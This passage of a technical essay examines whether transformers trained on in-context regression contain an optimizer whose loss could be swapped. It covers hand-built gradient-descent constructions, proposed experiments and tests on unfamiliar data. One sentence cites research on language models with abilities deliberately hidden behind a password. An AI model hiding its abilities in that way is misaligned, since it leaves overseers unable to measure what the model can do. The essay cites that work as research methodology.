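| Internal state changed, same examples | The new loss's answer for those examples | A damaged answer, or the old one | The new state may carry an answer instead of a goal |
| Small change to the weights | Similar small changes work for many losses | Each loss needs its own changes, and unlike losses need more | Related losses share much of their arithmetic |

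The prompt test is one-sided for the usual regression transformer because its training prompts have no convention for stating a loss. Even if the model had a replaceable objective, there would be no reason to expect an unfamiliar symbol in the prompt to change it. Success without further training would be striking, but failure would be expected whether the model has a retargetable optimizer or a fixed routine.

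If a network has no input for specifying its loss function, researchers can train it to use one. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) does this with image classifiers, using a technique called loss-conditional training. For each batch of data, the technique draws new parameters for the loss function, computes the loss with them, and also feeds them to the network. The aim is for one network to approximate many networks, each trained with a single loss. Because this training rewards switching between losses on request, the informative cases are losses outside the range used in training.

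Zhang and Ma offer a useful standard for internal states, though they apply it to switches of method, not objective. The network's method must change when the hidden family does and stay the same when only the prompt's formatting changes. A targeted edit to the activations must also alter the method more than it harms the answer. To make the edit, they run the network on a prompt that favors another method, record part of its internal state, and insert that part while the network processes the original prompt. They compare this with inserting states from random prompts, prompts that favor the same method, and prompts that favor the wrong one.

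A test of objectives would also need different data in the donor and recipient prompts, to distinguish a transferred objective from a copied answer. Suppose every x equals 1, the donor prompt specifies absolute error and has outputs 0, 0 and 9, and the recipient prompt specifies squared error and has outputs 2, 3 and 10. If the inserted state encodes the objective, the recipient's answer should move from 5, the mean of its own outputs, to 3, their median. An answer of 0 would mean that the edit had merely copied the donor's result. An ordinary regression transformer can't supply a donor state, because it never minimizes absolute error. A researcher would have to search for a suitable internal state, and with enough freedom that search could construct the new behavior instead of finding it in the model.

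Editing weights raises the same problem more severely, because enough edits can turn any network into any other network of the same shape. Whether an edit has retargeted the optimizer or replaced it depends on how large the edit is.

### Measuring the cost of redirection

In the same reply, Chan quoted a definition from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) that suggests a way to measure that size. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean finding a good prompt or training on a small amount of data. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional.

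One possible experiment, which is a proposal and not an established test, would start with a transformer trained on squared error and train it further to make the predictions that minimizing a different loss would give. For each noisy prompt, the target would be the prediction of the weight vector that minimizes the new loss on the prompt's examples. One would count the prompts the network needs to reach a fixed accuracy, then repeat the training from random weights. If the trained network needs 1,000 prompts and the fresh one needs a million, redirecting the optimizer takes a thousandth as many prompts as learning from scratch. If both need about a million, the old optimizer contributed almost nothing.

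One could also count bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure of how much usable information a network absorbs during tuning:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the network's loss on the i-th training example just before it learns from it, and L is the final network's average loss on fresh examples. With losses of 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits and a final average of 2, the excess description length is 4 bits. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same scores before tuning. In language models, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts how many parameters one has to train, which is closer to Chan's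 question about how much of a circuit may change.

The measure uses probabilities, but a regression transformer outputs a number. To apply the measure to regression, one would have to treat that number as the center of a probability distribution, such as a normal curve of fixed width. The result also depends on the training method, so both networks have to be trained the same way.

Even if a network needed little tuning to switch to a new loss, it could still have a fixed routine. A routine for squared error already computes each example's error and multiplies it by the input, and a routine for absolute error can reuse both steps. A better test would compare several losses, including some that need quite different arithmetic, such as the largest error. If the network has a replaceable objective, switching to any of these losses should take little tuning and change the same small part of the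 network. A fixed routine should need more tuning the less the new loss resembles the original. It would also be useful to tune a baseline network that had seen the same prompts but learned something simpler, such as reporting the average output. If that network needed equally little tuning, the ease of switching would come from familiarity with the prompts and not from any optimizer.

### Misleading failures and successes

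A network can miss the least-squares answer because it has learned which weight vectors to expect. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the best predictor for two kinds of training. If training draws from a finite list of weight vectors, the best predictor averages the listed vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. If every prompt gets a fresh vector from a normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression. The two predictors can differ considerably when the prompt has few examples. Longer prompts help to diagnose a ridge-like prior, because XᵀX grows while the penalty λ stays the same. They do not help with a finite list, because an average of the listed vectors cannot reach a vector far outside their range, however many examples the prompt contains. In both cases, a network that predicts optimally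 for its training distribution may still fail on an unusual weight vector.

Numerical limits can produce a similar failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a network can learn to rescale its gradient steps to suit the typical shape of its training inputs. This speeds up convergence on familiar prompts, but it can make the steps too large on others. With one weight and noiseless data, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the average squared input. If η = 0.5 and c = 1, the error halves each time, and about 3 percent of it remains after five steps. If the inputs triple, c becomes 9, the factor becomes −3.5, and the error grows to about 525 times its original size in five steps. The objective has not changed, and textbook gradient descent with the same learning rate fails in the same way. Researchers should therefore compare the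 network with textbook gradient descent before they conclude anything from a failure on unusual inputs.

Even a system designed to accept new objectives may handle them badly. Learned optimizers are networks trained to do the job of gradient descent on other networks. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) reports that they often struggle on unfamiliar tasks despite training on thousands of others. The result of a test for retargetability also depends on the method used. *The Elicitation Game* describes language models with abilities deliberately hidden behind a password. Fine-tuning was the best way to recover those abilities without the password, prompting with examples worked moderately well, and steering the activations was ineffective. So failing to redirect a regression transformer by steering does not rule out a replaceable objective.

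A model's success can be misleading when its training was broader than it appears. For example, a large language model that fits a median on request may have read many explanations and programs for doing so. Small transformers are easier to judge because researchers choose all the training data and can withhold a loss altogether. But a network might still approximate the withheld loss by blending methods it already has. Zhang and Ma therefore compare their transformers with systems that mix several standard solvers in proportions that depend on the prompt.

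One could choose the withheld loss so that blending the trained answers fails. Suppose the network receives a number p along with the examples, has to minimize the sum of |error|ᵖ, and is trained only on values of p from 1 to 2. For the outputs 0, 0 and 9, the right answer rises from 0 at p = 1 to 3 at p = 2. At p = 4 it is about 3.98, which is higher than any weighted average of the trained answers. A network might still reach it by extending the trend in p, so the test would need many data sets on which simple extrapolation gives the wrong answer.

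## What the mathematical constructions fix and what they leave open

Several papers that support the gradient-descent claim describe transformers whose weights the researchers chose by hand. Because every part of such a network is understood, one can find exactly where its objective enters the computation and work out what replacing that objective would require.

### One attention layer, one gradient step

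The construction by von Oswald and colleagues puts both parts of an example, (xⱼ, yⱼ), into each token. A final query token holds (x, 0), where x is the new input and 0 is a placeholder for the prediction. In Garg and colleagues' prompts, x and y are in separate tokens, but an earlier attention layer can copy each y into the token of its x.

Suppose that the outputs are single numbers and that gradient descent starts from w = 0. The layer then needs only these matrices, written with a semicolon between rows:

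W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0],  W_V = [0 0; 0 −1],  P = (η/N) I.

The key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q both keep x and erase y, so the dot product of a key and a query is xᵢ·xⱼ. The value matrix W_V erases x and turns yᵢ into −yᵢ. The projection matrix P multiplies the result by η/N before the layer adds it to the token. Summing over the N examples, the layer leaves every x alone and changes each label to

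yⱼ − (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ).

One gradient step on squared error from w = 0 gives w₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. So the layer has subtracted w₁·xⱼ from each label yⱼ, leaving the residual. The query token's label entry, which started at zero, is now −w₁·x, and flipping its sign gives the prediction.

The layer updates the data instead of the weights. It changes each label from yᵢ to yᵢ − w₁·xᵢ, and no token contains w₁. Since w = 0 has the same error on the new labels as w₁ has on the old ones, a second layer with the same matrices can start from w = 0 again. Its values are the negated new labels, w₁·xᵢ − yᵢ, which are the errors that the second gradient step needs. K stacked layers perform K gradient steps.

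The trick works because a squared-error step uses each error r directly. A different loss would require replacing r with ℓ′(r), the derivative of its penalty. The construction has no component that computes ℓ′, so it has no component where a different loss could be specified. This exactly matches nostalgebraist's description of a fixed derivative.

### Switching the layer to absolute error

Of the examples (1, 2), (3, 6) and (2, 30), the first two lie on the line y = 2x and the third is an outlier. Fitting y = wx by least squares gives w = 80/14, or about 5.7, because the outlier pulls the line upward. Minimizing absolute error gives w = 2, which fits the first two examples perfectly and stays the same however far the third is from the line.

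Suppose w starts at 0 and η/N is 0.1. All three predictions are then too low, so a step on absolute error raises w by 0.1 × (1 + 3 + 2), to 0.6. The layer can take the same step with its squared-error arithmetic if someone replaces the labels 2, 6 and 30 with their signs, which are all 1.

At w = 0.6 the predictions are 0.6, 1.8 and 1.2, still below the true labels, so the next step on absolute error should add another 0.6 and bring w to 1.2. But the tokens now hold 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The next layer uses these numbers as they are and changes w by 0.1 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2) = −0.24, which lowers it to 0.36. The transformer is fitting a line to three labels of 1, and with more layers w will settle at 6/14, about 0.43.

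| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, true labels | 8 | 4.8 | 6.08 | About 5.7 |
| Absolute error, true labels | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Close to 2 |
| Squared-error layers, labels replaced by signs | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.456 | About 0.43 |

Relabelling redirects only one step. Someone could keep the later steps going in the right direction by working out the true errors and supplying new signs after every layer, but they would then be doing the part of the optimization that the network cannot do.

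Stacking more of these layers or changing the learning rate does not make them minimize absolute error, because the prediction is still a sum of the labels, each multiplied by a number that depends only on the inputs. Suppose every x is 1. The best prediction for the labels 0, 0 and 9 is then their median, 0, whatever order they come in. Adding the three possible orderings position by position gives the labels 9, 9 and 9. A weighted sum that predicts 0 for each ordering must also predict 0 for these labels, but their median is 9.

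An MLP layer can provide the missing nonlinear function of the error. Before each attention layer, an MLP could write the sign of each token's current error into a spare coordinate. The attention layer would take its values from that coordinate and still subtract the result from the true labels. The network would then follow the second row of the table. Two ReLU units, which compute max(t, 0), can approximate the sign with a steep ramp from −1 to 1. Strictly speaking, a ramp is the derivative of a Huber loss, which behaves like squared error for small errors and absolute error for large ones.

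Chan asks how much a circuit can change before it becomes a new circuit, and this repair is a borderline case. It keeps all the attention machinery but must add a new component to every layer. Minimizing the largest error would require more changes, because attention would have to compare the errors before an MLP could act on them.

Ordinary transformers contain MLPs, but constructions often use them to transform the inputs. In another result by von Oswald and colleagues, an MLP transforms each input x into m(x), and attention then takes a gradient step on the squared error of w·m(x). Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025), in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning*, show that nonlinear functions require something like this, by proving that linear attention alone, at any depth, cannot predict them better than the best linear fit. Adding a layer that multiplies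 features together lets the network fit quadratic functions. With 20 input variables there are 231 constant, linear and quadratic terms, and attention fits their coefficients by a least-squares step. Applying a nonlinearity to the inputs enlarges the family of functions the network can learn, but changing the loss requires a nonlinearity that acts on the errors.

### What the best layer stores about its training data

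The loss is not all that a network can have built in. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights minimize the training loss of a single linear attention layer. The answer is one gradient step with a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient. If the input variables are independent with variances λ₁ to λ_d, and each training prompt has n examples, the layer multiplies the i-th entry of the gradient step by

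1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ).

The rescaling is useful because inputs that vary more produce larger gradients. In a long prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ is close to λₖ times the true weight for each variable k, so dividing by λₖ recovers the weight in a single step. With variances of 1 and 0.25, the multipliers are 1 and 4 for very long prompts, and about 0.82 and 2.5 for prompts of 10 examples. The second term in the denominator shrinks the step when the prompt has too few examples to be reliable.

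Ordinary least squares also corrects for the spread of the inputs, but it does so with the inverse of XᵀX, which is computed from the data being fitted. The trained layer's correction is fixed in its weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Ahn and colleagues draw a similar contrast between Adagrad, a standard optimizer that adjusts its step sizes to the individual problem, and their two-layer network, which adjusts them to the training distribution.

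Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, reached the same preconditioner by analyzing the training process. They also derived a formula for the trained layer's prediction, including on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose a single input variable has variance 1 in training, and the test inputs are three times as large. The average of yᵢxᵢ is then about 9w, but the layer's fixed correction is set for an average of about w, so the prediction is nine times too large. A longer prompt does not help, because it only makes the average more precise. Zhang and colleagues also trained the layer on prompts whose inputs had different spreads, but it was still brittle because a single layer has room for only one correction. Their larger, nonlinear transformers were more robust.

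What the layer learns also depends on the length of the training prompts. With one variable of variance 1 and training prompts of 10 examples, the denominator above is 1.2, so the layer's answers are about 83 percent of the correct size even if the test prompt is infinitely long. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, found that length can change the form of the preconditioner as well as its size. For a two-layer linear transformer with shared weights and two input variables, the best preconditioner only stretches or shrinks the gradient when prompts have fewer than 15 examples. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient.

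When the labels change but the inputs keep their training distribution, the layer approaches the best linear predictor under squared error for whatever labels the prompt contains, according to the formula by Zhang and colleagues. This requires both training and test prompts to be long. The labels can be noisy or follow a curve that never appeared in training. The layer is therefore quite general over tasks, but it always returns a least-squares fit, even when outliers make that a poor choice.

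A softmax layer can store something even narrower. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) study prompts in which every input is one of K mutually perpendicular vectors. To predict an output, the layer only has to find earlier examples with the same input and copy their label, so training teaches it to match each vector with itself. If the test vectors are perpendicular to all the training vectors, every comparison scores zero, so the layer weights all the examples equally and does no better than random guessing.

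Deeper linear transformers can adapt to some extent to the inputs in front of them. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their multi-layer networks behaved like a variant of gradient descent that they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at every layer, according to

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x,

where the columns of X are the prompt's own inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs are most spread out. If the sums of squares along two directions are 1 and 0.25, for instance, and γ is 0.3, they become about 0.49 and 0.21. The ratio between them falls from 4 to 2.3, so a single learning rate suits both directions better. GD++ is therefore more flexible than a fixed preconditioner. Its flexibility concerns the shape of the data, though, and it still uses the errors linearly.

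### Constructions for other losses

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the most general construction of this kind in *Transformers as Statisticians*. Its attention layers use ReLU instead of the standard softmax, and each token carries the current weight vector alongside x and y. They consider losses that average a penalty over the examples, where the penalty is convex (bowl-shaped) in the prediction and a sum of ReLUs can approximate its derivative. For any such loss, they prove that a transformer with L + 1 layers can approximate L steps of gradient descent, provided that the step size and the solution stay within set bounds. The bound on the total error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

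In this construction, specific attention heads encode the loss. Each head handles one ReLU in the sum, and together they compute the loss's derivative. Squared error needs two heads, because its derivative is proportional to the residual r, and r = ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r). The logistic loss, a standard choice for yes-or-no labels, has a curved derivative that a finite sum of ReLUs can only approximate, and the number of heads grows roughly with 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks. The theorem doesn't cover exact absolute error, because the derivative jumps from −1 to 1 and a finite sum of ReLUs is continuous. It does cover Huber losses, which replace the jump with a ramp, but it requires smaller steps as the ramp gets steeper.

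A person could thus swap one convex loss for another by rewriting only the heads that compute the derivative in each layer. This is close to retargeting the optimizer by editing its weights, but no prompt could make the same change. The loss must also be an average of per-example penalties, which rules out using the largest error as the loss.

Bai and colleagues' separate results for particular methods show what else the weights have to specify. Their ridge-regression network has a fixed penalty λ and works only if the spread of the data lies between two bounds chosen in advance. The wider the allowed range, the more layers the network needs. If the upper bound plus λ is five times the lower bound plus λ, making the error tolerance ten times stricter adds about 23 layers. For their Lasso network, making the tolerance on the loss ten times stricter requires ten times as many layers.

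In the Lasso network, attention takes an ordinary squared-error step, and an MLP then applies soft-thresholding, which moves each weight a fixed amount toward zero without passing it. With a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 2 becomes 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0. Only the MLP handles Lasso's penalty on the weights, so someone could change or remove the penalty without changing attention, but the squared error would remain.

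*Transformers with Signatures* (Cheng, Guo and Hambly, 2026) describes a Lasso construction that is closer to the architecture of current language models. It uses softmax attention with two heads per layer, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and an MLP that does the soft-thresholding exactly. The inputs are paths, such as the price history of a stock. A fixed formula converts each path into a list of numbers called its signature, and weighted sums of those numbers can approximate any continuous function on a suitably bounded set of paths. One Lasso solver can therefore learn many different functions from examples, including the payoff of a financial option with undisclosed terms. This variety comes entirely from the signature, since the network minimizes the same objective for every function.

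### Choosing from a built-in list

Bai and colleagues also construct transformers that use different methods for different prompts. In one design, the network divides the prompt's examples into two groups and runs K methods on the first group, such as ridge regression with K different penalties. It then scores each result on the second group, and three layers are enough to output a blend of the methods that scored close to the best. Each method has its own objective, but the network selects among them using a validation loss that is also fixed in its weights. For ridge regression, that loss is squared error, so the different penalties are all ways to predict well by the same fixed criterion.

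Another design comes closer to changing the objective itself. A single attention layer with six heads checks whether every label in the prompt is 0 or 1. If so, the network performs logistic regression, and if the labels vary continuously, it performs least squares with high probability. The prompt determines which loss the network minimizes, as in Chan's example of a circuit that can use several kinds of error.

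But the network contains both methods in full, along with a test for choosing between them. No labels in the prompt can make it minimize a third loss, because it has no method for doing so. Adding one requires more heads, and in the ridge design the number of heads grows in proportion to the number of penalties. The trained transformers that Bai and colleagues tested also adapt to the kind of data in the prompt, but that alone does not show whether they have this structure or a more flexible one.

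### Putting the program in the prompt

In the networks described so far, the researcher sets the possible objectives when choosing the weights. With a programmable transformer, the prompt would set the objective, much as a computer runs different programs on the same hardware. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) explore this comparison in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. A looped transformer feeds its output back in as its next input, so a few layers can run for as many rounds as a computation needs. According to Bai and colleagues, this work also approximates gradient descent on general losses, by making softmax act like a sigmoid (an S-shaped function), and implements stochastic gradient descent on two-layer neural networks.

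On a fully programmable machine, the absolute-error example would be a short program: compute the errors, replace each error with its sign, multiply by the inputs, update w and repeat. Deleting the sign step would turn it into gradient descent on squared error. The machine could minimize a loss that nobody considered when setting its weights, which a network with a built-in list of losses cannot do.

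As with Hu and colleagues' frozen network, however, the optimizer would then be in the prompt, and the transformer would only execute it.

One can also design something in between, with the optimizer in the weights and only the objective in the prompt. Suppose every token contains a number p between 0 and 1, and an MLP turns each error r into approximately

p·r + (1 − p)·sign(r)

before attention uses it. At p = 1 the network descends squared error, at p = 0 absolute error, and for values between them a mixture of the two. In the three-example problem, p = 0.5 would give a first step to 4.3, halfway between 8 and 0.6. This invented network is retargetable in the full sense of the word, though over a very small class of objectives. Nothing about the architecture rules it out, so the reason to doubt that regression transformers contain such a thing has to come from how they are trained.

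### Written in weights, or found by training

Most of the theorems about these networks show that suitable weights exist, which Ahn and colleagues distinguish from whether training finds them. For a single linear layer, the gradient step minimizes the training loss, and Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches it, at least from a particular kind of starting point and in an idealized limit of infinitely many prompts and infinitely small updates.

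These results are weaker evidence about retargetability than they seem. For networks of several layers, Ahn and colleagues mostly restrict the weights to a form in which every possible setting carries out preconditioned gradient descent on squared error. Training can then adjust the preconditioners, but it cannot produce a different loss or a replaceable one. The proof that the optimum is a squared-error routine is correct, but the restriction on the weights had already excluded the alternatives.

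Ahn and colleagues also prove a theorem for a single attention layer with a ReLU. If some of the weights are set to zero in advance and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best weights have the same form as without the ReLU, apart from their scale. This is evidence that training on ordinary regression doesn't lead the layer to use an available nonlinearity to optimize a different objective. The evidence is mild because this ReLU acts only on the comparison between inputs, never on the errors.

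The guarantees get weaker with more layers. Ahn and colleagues show that weights implementing certain preconditioned methods sit at or arbitrarily near critical points, where the training loss is locally flat. They do not show that these weights are the best or that there are no other critical points, and they prove that there can be several. Their three-layer training runs did end up near the predicted weights.

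Bai and colleagues instead prove that if training finds the transformer with the lowest loss on enough training prompts, that transformer will predict new prompts nearly as well as the one they constructed. Real training isn't guaranteed to find the lowest-loss transformer. Even when it does, the theorem covers only how well that transformer predicts, so it might use a completely different algorithm from the constructed one.

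Even for least squares, a transformer could use a very different algorithm from gradient descent. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, Hagiwara (2026) writes that it is still unclear whether training produces the gradient-descent solvers in the literature. Hagiwara built a two-layer network that solves regression with one input variable without gradient descent. The first layer subtracts the averages of x and y. The second computes how much x and y vary together and how much x varies alone, then divides the first quantity by the second to get the slope.

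Attention can multiply and add but cannot divide directly, so the network uses layer normalization, a standard operation that divides the entries of a vector by their standard deviation. If the largest entries are V and −V, where V is the variance of x, the operation divides the small remaining entries by a multiple of V. The network computes the answer from a formula, with negligible error, so under the 2019 definition it would not be an optimizer, let alone a retargetable one. Hagiwara reports that a network trained to output least-squares estimates, with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, does use this method.

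The role of training is clearest in the invented network with the adjustable number p. If p equals 1 in every training prompt, the training loss depends only on what the network does at p = 1. A network that can switch to absolute error would then score no better than a simpler one that ignores p, so training could produce the switch only by accident. With loss-conditional training, which varies the loss function and gives the network the loss function's parameters as input, having the switch would lower the training loss.

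## Experiments that keep the task and change the data

Training determines which of these possible networks appears, so researchers have tested trained networks. The simplest tests keep regression as the task and change some property of the data, such as the size of the inputs or the direction of the weight vectors. A network that has only learned good guesses for prompts like those in its training data should do badly on unfamiliar ones, while a network that runs least squares or gradient descent should fail only where those methods fail.

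### Which shifts break the textbook methods

With noiseless outputs and enough examples, exact least squares recovers w regardless of its size or direction, or the size of the inputs. A fixed number of gradient steps from w = 0 leaves some error. The prediction is linear in the known outputs, so multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies the prediction by ten and the squared error by a hundred. Changing the sign of all the outputs changes the sign of the prediction and leaves the squared error the same. Ridge regression also has both properties.

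Changing the inputs is a less informative test than changing the outputs. Larger inputs can also make textbook gradient descent or a stored preconditioner fail, so a network that fails on rescaled inputs may still be running gradient descent. But if it fails when the outputs are rescaled or their signs are flipped, it is not running any of these three methods from start to finish.

### Unusual prompts for a broadly trained network

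Garg and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind on their 20-dimensional network. Its baseline error on ordinary prompts was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

In one test, all the inputs in a prompt came from a random 10-dimensional subspace. Ten examples then determine the output for every input in that subspace, since any further input is a linear combination of them. The network's error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20, close to what least squares achieves. In another test, every example input had the same pattern of positive and negative entries, while the final input usually had a different one. The error rose only to 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40. A method that copies the outputs of nearby examples would have done much worse, because no example was nearby. When the final input was perpendicular to all the examples, so that they carried no information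 about its output, the network's output was close to zero, as it is for the minimum-norm least-squares solution.

The network did less well when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others. When the variance along the i-th direction was proportional to 1/i², the network matched least squares for the first 10 examples, and then its error levelled off. Gradient descent also does poorly on such data, because the largest variance is 400 times the smallest and no single learning rate suits both.

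Changes of scale gave mixed results. With 40 examples, the errors were:

| Factor | Weights scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Garg and colleagues call the network relatively robust to scaled weights, and its error is small in absolute terms. But tripling the weights triples the outputs, so a method linear in the outputs would have an error of at most nine times 0.0006, or 0.0054. The network's error with tripled weights was five times that limit.

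These tests are fairly easy, because training had included inputs and weight vectors in every direction. Most of the test prompts combined these familiar directions in unfamiliar ways. The results are strong evidence that the transformers don't use nearest-neighbor methods, but they don't show what happens when the directions are new.

### Precision and larger outputs

If each layer of a transformer performs a step of an iterative method, deeper transformers should give more precise answers. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, using noiseless problems with 20 examples and 5 unknown weights. At first, precision improved faster with each added layer than gradient descent improves with each step, but there was little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The best networks had a squared error of about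 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent with the same numerical precision keeps improving until its error is about a million times smaller.

This plateau is weaker evidence against gradient descent than it looks, because a gradient step multiplies numbers from the prompt and softmax attention multiplies imprecisely. Liu and colleagues trained separate transformers to multiply pairs of numbers, and even with eight layers the error was 10⁻⁶, whereas two layers could copy or linearly transform numbers with an error of 10⁻⁸. They also proved that a single layer of softmax attention with one head cannot square its inputs exactly. A transformer might therefore be running gradient descent and plateau because its multiplication is imprecise.

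Their second test is harder to explain this way. They gave the inputs of every problem the same spread, so that one learning rate suited them all, and trained a 12-layer transformer. Then they made each problem's weights, and hence its outputs, ten times larger. The transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 10⁸, whereas a linear method's error would have grown by a factor of 100.

Liu and colleagues obtained much better generalization from BaseConv, a network that replaces attention with convolutions and multiplications. They gave it the examples and a current guess at the weights, and trained it only to compute the gradient of the squared error at that guess. A loop outside the network then updated the guess and called the network again. Together, the network and loop reached an error of about 10⁻¹², and their loss of accuracy on unfamiliar outputs was 10,000 times smaller than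 the transformer's.

Neither BaseConv's design nor training on single gradients was sufficient by itself. A BaseConv network trained on the whole problem did no better than a standard transformer. A linear attention network trained on single gradients was as precise on familiar problems as a BaseConv network with the same training, but it was nearly as bad as the transformer on unfamiliar ones. Its repeated steps also eventually diverged, even though linear attention can represent the gradient exactly. The successful system is an odd candidate for a retargetable optimizer. Its loop would accept the gradient of another loss, but researchers wrote the loop and trained the network inside it to return one particular gradient.

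*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) studies the effect of larger outputs more closely. The researchers trained a separate 12-layer transformer for polynomials of each degree from 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. They distinguish two definitions of in-context learning. Under the weaker definition, the network predicts accurately for new functions and inputs from the training distribution. Under the stronger one, its error stays within a fixed bound for every function in the class, at any input, given any examples that determine the function. Least squares meets the stronger definition for linear functions.

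All six networks passed the weaker test. Naim and colleagues then widened the range of the coefficients without changing the inputs. The table below gives the squared errors for straight lines, f(x) = ax + b. The last column comes from a calculation explained after the table, not from their experiments.

| Largest coefficient | Transformer | Retrained without final normalization | Polynomial kernel ridge regression | Perfect regression, answers capped at ±2 |
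|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.0000044 | 0.000022 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.000094 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.00021 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 0.00067 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 10.36 | 12.18 | 0.0011 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 0.0023 | 26.0 |

Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on transformed inputs. Its predictions are linear in the outputs, so its error should grow about a hundredfold over the table, and it does. The transformer's error grows by a factor of three million. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 44 in the last row, only moderately worse than the transformer's. The curves for the other five degrees look similar.

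Even gradient descent with a fixed number of steps fails the stronger definition, because its error grows with the outputs and eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The transformer's failure is still notable because its error grows much faster than that of any linear method.

### Narrow output or narrow algorithm

Part of the explanation is that these transformers cannot produce large numbers. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, 2024) had already reported this in more than 30 networks with up to 18 layers. As the correct answer grew, the predictions stopped at upper and lower "boundary values", often near the largest and smallest outputs in the training data. Training on a wider range of functions moved the boundaries outward but made the networks less precise on ordinary functions.

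Naim, Bolte and Asher traced the hard limit to the final normalization step, a standard component that rescales the token's vector to a roughly fixed length just before the transformer computes its answer. Since the readout is a fixed continuous function of this vector, they could prove that the answer stays within some bound whatever the prompt contains. A network with this component therefore fails the stronger definition for every non-constant polynomial, even if its earlier layers perform regression perfectly.

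In training, a, b and x never exceed 1 in size, so no output exceeds 2 in size. Suppose a network did perfect regression but replaced any answer above 2 or below −2 with the nearer limit. Averaging its squared error over the same test functions gives the last column of the table, which closely follows the transformer's errors. The transformer could therefore have learned a general regression algorithm, with only its outputs restricted to the training range.

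Naim and colleagues reject that reading because of what happened when they removed the normalization. A network that they trained from scratch without it has no hard limit on its answers, yet its errors grew just as fast. They also multiplied all the outputs in ordinary prompts by a factor α and measured

r(α) = (average size of the new predictions) / (α × average size of the old ones).

For least squares, r(α) is always 1, but for both transformers it fell well below 1 as α grew. The paper concludes that the limit on the output was not masking a regression algorithm that scales properly.

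These experiments do not fully settle the matter. The retrained network never had to give an answer larger than 2 either, so it may have learned to level off without a component that forces it to. The ratio r(α) would also fall if a network did perfect regression but capped its answers. In another experiment, Naim and colleagues removed the normalization from a trained network without retraining it, and the error rose to 434 even on familiar prompts. They interpret this result cautiously because the readout had only ever received normalized vectors. Normalization can also be part of the solver, as in Hagiwara's two-layer network.

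A better test would use prompts with large outputs but a small correct answer, such as f(x) = 10x at x = 0.1. A network whose only problem was a limited output range would correctly answer 1, while a network that could not use large outputs in its examples would get this wrong. The table weakly suggests that both problems are present. For coefficients up to 10, the transformer's error exceeds the capped regression's by about 1.1, whereas a linear method with the transformer's original precision would have a total error of about 0.0009. But the size of this gap depends on exactly where the network's answers level off.

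One could also correct the scaling outside the network, by dividing all the outputs in these test prompts by the largest possible coefficient, running the network on the resulting ordinary training prompts, and multiplying its answers by the same coefficient. Naim and colleagues tried something similar, using a scale taken from each prompt's own outputs, and report that it changed the size of the errors but not the pattern of failure. Dividing by the largest possible coefficient has to work when only the coefficients change, so the persistent failures presumably come from how they estimated the scale or from changes to the inputs.

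They also propose a second cause, in the attention layers. When the final input lay far outside the training range, attention in the first layer concentrated on very few tokens. They measured this with

1 / Σⱼ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j. The measure equals 40 if attention is spread evenly over 40 tokens and 1 if it all falls on one. With final inputs from a range nine times the usual width, the average was about 1.8. A layer that draws on so little of the prompt has trouble adapting to the function in it. But when Naim and colleagues forced the attention to spread out, accuracy did not recover, whether they did so after training or throughout it. Several other forms of attention, including linear attention, failed in the same general way. Concentrated attention clearly accompanies the failures, but the evidence that it causes them is thin.

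### Directions missing from training

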